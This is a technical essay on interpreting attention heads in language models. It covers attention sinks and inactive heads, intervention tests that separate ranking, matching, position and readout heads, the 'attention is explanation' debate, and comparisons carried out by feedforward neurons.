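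One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Among the value vectors Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the first token's was the smallest and the apostrophe's the largest. The attention row is therefore sharp in both cases, but the head adds much to the current token's vector only when it attends to the apostrophe.

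*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value are both unusually short, but that the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token attracts attention without having a large key.

### How sinks distort measures of sharpness

Low entropy can even be a sign that a head is doing nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it as one of twelve such signs in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero in 14 language models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads for a given input and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

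The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Checking only the weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that removing the heads with the most weight on the first token had very little effect.

Attention weights should therefore be read together with the value vectors. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends looking for tokens that combine a high weight with a short value vector. This check is necessary even in models with a learned sink in the softmax denominator, because the first token still gets substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a sink.

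A short value vector doesn't identify every sink, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two types in vision transformers. Some sinks have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and let a head do almost nothing. Others have value vectors of ordinary length and send the same information to many positions. Setting a sink's value vector to zero distinguishes the two types, because it has little effect for the first but changes the network's later vectors for the second.

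A sink can also hide a choice among the remaining items. Suppose a row gives 0.90 to a sink with a value vector near zero, 0.095 to option A, 0.004 to B and 0.001 to C. The gap of 2.2 between the two highest scores only separates the sink from A. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights gives A 0.95. Rescaling keeps the ratios between the options, so the new weights show how strongly the head favors A over B and C, although its output is only about a tenth as large as it would be without the sink. When a row contains a sink, I would report the measures of sharpness both with and without it.

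### Three options worth 5, 4 and 1

An invented example shows how to tell the five processes apart. Options A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 1. The text starts with the options, in the order A, C, B, and a head at the last token gives A a weight of 0.98. Five different heads could have produced this:

- The ranking head's score is four times the value, so the scores are 20, 16 and 4.
- The matching head looks for something red, and only A is red.
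- The position head prefers items near the beginning.
- The sink head rests on the first token of the text, which happens to belong to A.
- The readout head receives a query into which earlier layers have written that A is the best option.

The table gives the option that gets the most weight after each change.

| Change | Ranking | Matching | Position | Sink | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
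| Raise B from 4 to 6 | B | A | A | A | B |
| Delete A from the text | B | none stands out | C | C | B |
| Hide A from this head only | B | none stands out | C | none stands out | none stands out |
| Change the order to C, B, A | A | A | C | C | A |

**Raising the runner-up.** It is best to raise B's value in small steps. As it rises from 4 to 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, the ranking head's weight on A falls from 0.98 to 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02. The head's choice flips at 5, which is also where the ranking flips. A flip at a different value would suggest that the score depends on a related quantity, such as the number of digits.

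The steps should continue until B's value is well past the winner's. A head that applies a fixed threshold, favouring anything worth at least 5, would split its weight equally once B reached 5 and would still do so at 6, because it doesn't compare the options with each other.

One test is to remove the winning option. If the head then attends to the second-best option, it probably ranks the losing options too. But if the options are listed from best to worst as A, B, C, deleting A also moves B to the front, so the position head, which attends to whichever option comes first, would pass by accident.

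Deleting A from the text and hiding it from this head are different tests. After a deletion, the earlier layers process a new text and can compute a new choice, which the readout head then fetches. Hiding A means setting its score to minus infinity in this head alone, so the earlier layers' choice stays the same. The ranking head still has scores of 16 for B and 4 for C, so B takes nearly all the weight, whereas the readout head's scores don't favor either one.

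Hiding an item doesn't require another run of the model, because the ratios between the remaining weights stay the same. In the ranking head's original row, B already has over 100,000 times the weight of C. But the test can mislead if the earlier layers have passed along a full ranking and not just the winner.

Three options can be tested in all six orders. If a head attends to A in every order, position doesn't determine where it attends. The head may still be matching or reading out a choice made earlier, rather than comparing the options.

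To test whether the keys already contain the result of a comparison, one can compute each option's key in a separate text without the other two options, then insert these keys into the head. If the head's choice stays the same, it didn't depend on the keys containing information about the other options. A separate test replaces the query with one from a text in which B was the best option. This should leave the ranking head's choice at A but change the readout head's choice to B.

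The order of the text restricts where a mark can be. In a left-to-right model, A's tokens can't carry the result of a comparison with options that come later. If A comes first and a head reads out that A has won, that information must have reached the head through the query.

To separate the effect of the keys from that of the values, an experimenter can run the model once with B worth 4 and once with B worth 6, then combine the keys from one run with the values from the other. If changing only the keys changes the answer, the head contributes by attending to a different option. If changing only the values changes it, the head attends to the same place but retrieves different information.

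Moving the 0.98 attention weight from A to B by hand should change the model's answer if the answer depends on this head. If the answer stays the same, the head may still have ranked the options correctly, but its ranking didn't affect that answer.

### Interventions on language models that choose

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used the query test on Llama-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave the model one list and asked for the fruit, then gave it another list and asked for the vehicle. In the second run, they replaced the queries of selected heads at the end of the prompt with those from the first run. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to a fruit in the second list, and the model usually named that fruit.

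The transplant made the model choose the intended item in 86% of cases for types of object and 84% for people's professions, but only 4% for words that rhyme. These heads match keys to a description rather than ranking them, because whether an item is a fruit is a yes-or-no question.

The process also depended on the format of the prompt. Transplanting the queries worked poorly when the question came before the list. Sharma and colleagues found that the model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's own vector, so the later heads only have to find the stored result. Conclusions from testing one prompt format may therefore be wrong for another.

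Changing a single head often had little effect because other filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the change, so Sharma and colleagues had to change a group of heads together. A null result from changing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part.

Positive results need controls as well. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected the five heads, out of 144, that mattered most for a copying task and disabled them on new examples. The effect was 0.412 nats, compared with an average of 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. But disabling the same five heads also affected an arithmetic task, and the difference between the two effects (0.139) was within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The experiment therefore showed that the heads mattered for copying, but not that they were specialised in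 it. A test of whether a head compares prices should likewise include a task in which prices play no role.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) tested the effects of keys and values separately in a model that has to pick a number when any number would do. Replacing the stored values of certain tokens while keeping their keys contributed more to the change in preference than replacing the keys did. The larger part of the effect therefore came from the content the heads fetched, not from a shift in where they attended. Most of the measured effect on reading these values was in layer 33, with a smaller part in layer 32. Attention outputs already differed in layer 30, so the preference may first appear before layer 33.

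*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied choices between options at different points in time by transplanting the outputs of attention and feedforward layers from one prompt to another. At the end of the prompt, the strongest attention layer shifted the preference by 0.308 and the strongest feedforward layer by 0.131. This is good evidence that attention carries much of the decision to the position where the model answers. But a readout head would produce the same result as a ranking head, so the experiment doesn't establish where the comparison happened.

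### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent text models with an attention layer. They found that they could often replace the attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the replacement weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

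The original finding is possible because different weights can give the same output. If three items have the values 10, 20 and 30, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give 20. Replacing one set of weights with the other shows that the particular weights didn't matter for that output, but not that the scores were unrelated to the task. Testing how a head selected items requires a different test from testing whether its selection affected the answer.

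Later work supports both the warning and part of the reply. The inactive heads and the two types of sink confirm that a pattern of weights alone can be misleading. But Sharma and colleagues, who cite Jain and Wallace as a reason for using interventions, selected their filter heads only by the effect on the model's answer, ignoring what the heads attended to. The combined attention of the selected heads still fell consistently on the items that fitted the description, so in this case the weights did reflect what the heads were doing.

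### Comparisons that the weights don't show

A head can rank the options correctly even when its attention is spread out. If it scores three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it gives them weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, which are in the right order but not sharp. Gollapudi and colleagues found heads that, on long inputs, still ranked the right document first while giving it little weight. Checking for a ranking therefore means comparing the order of the scores with the order of the values, over many lists.

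A model can also compare two numbers when its attention is completely even. Suppose the first number's value vector is (5, 0) and the second's is (0, 4). A head that gives each a weight of ½ outputs (2.5, 2). A feedforward unit can then subtract the second coordinate from the first and apply a ReLU, which gives ReLU(2.5 − 2) = 0.5. A positive result means that the first number is larger. If we swap the numbers, the unit outputs 0, though both attention weights are still ½.

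Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a comparison of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model for the larger of two two-digit numbers, using 1,000 pairs in both orders. The process has four main steps:

1. A head in layer 14, at the position of the second number, attends to the first number, whatever its size.
2. It copies the first number's size into the vector that already holds the second number's, along a different direction.
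3. Feedforward neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a single direction that encodes which of the two is larger.

Changing the copied numbers affects the answer mostly through six neurons in each of the two layers. When Hindupur and colleagues kept those twelve neurons fixed, the same changes had much less effect.

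The head in this process is a position head. If someone raised the smaller number past the larger one, the model's answer would change, but the head would still attend to the first number. The step test would correctly find no comparison in the head, even though the model does compare the numbers elsewhere.

The comparison produces a position in the list rather than a number. When Hindupur and colleagues transplanted internal vectors from a run on the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model output 3. The transplanted vectors carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then retrieved the first number from its own prompt.

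With three numbers, feedforward neurons make the comparisons before a later attention head uses the results. At the second number, the model stores whether that number is larger than the first, and at the third, whether that one is larger than both. The attention head, at the end of the prompt, then combines these results to find the position of the largest number.
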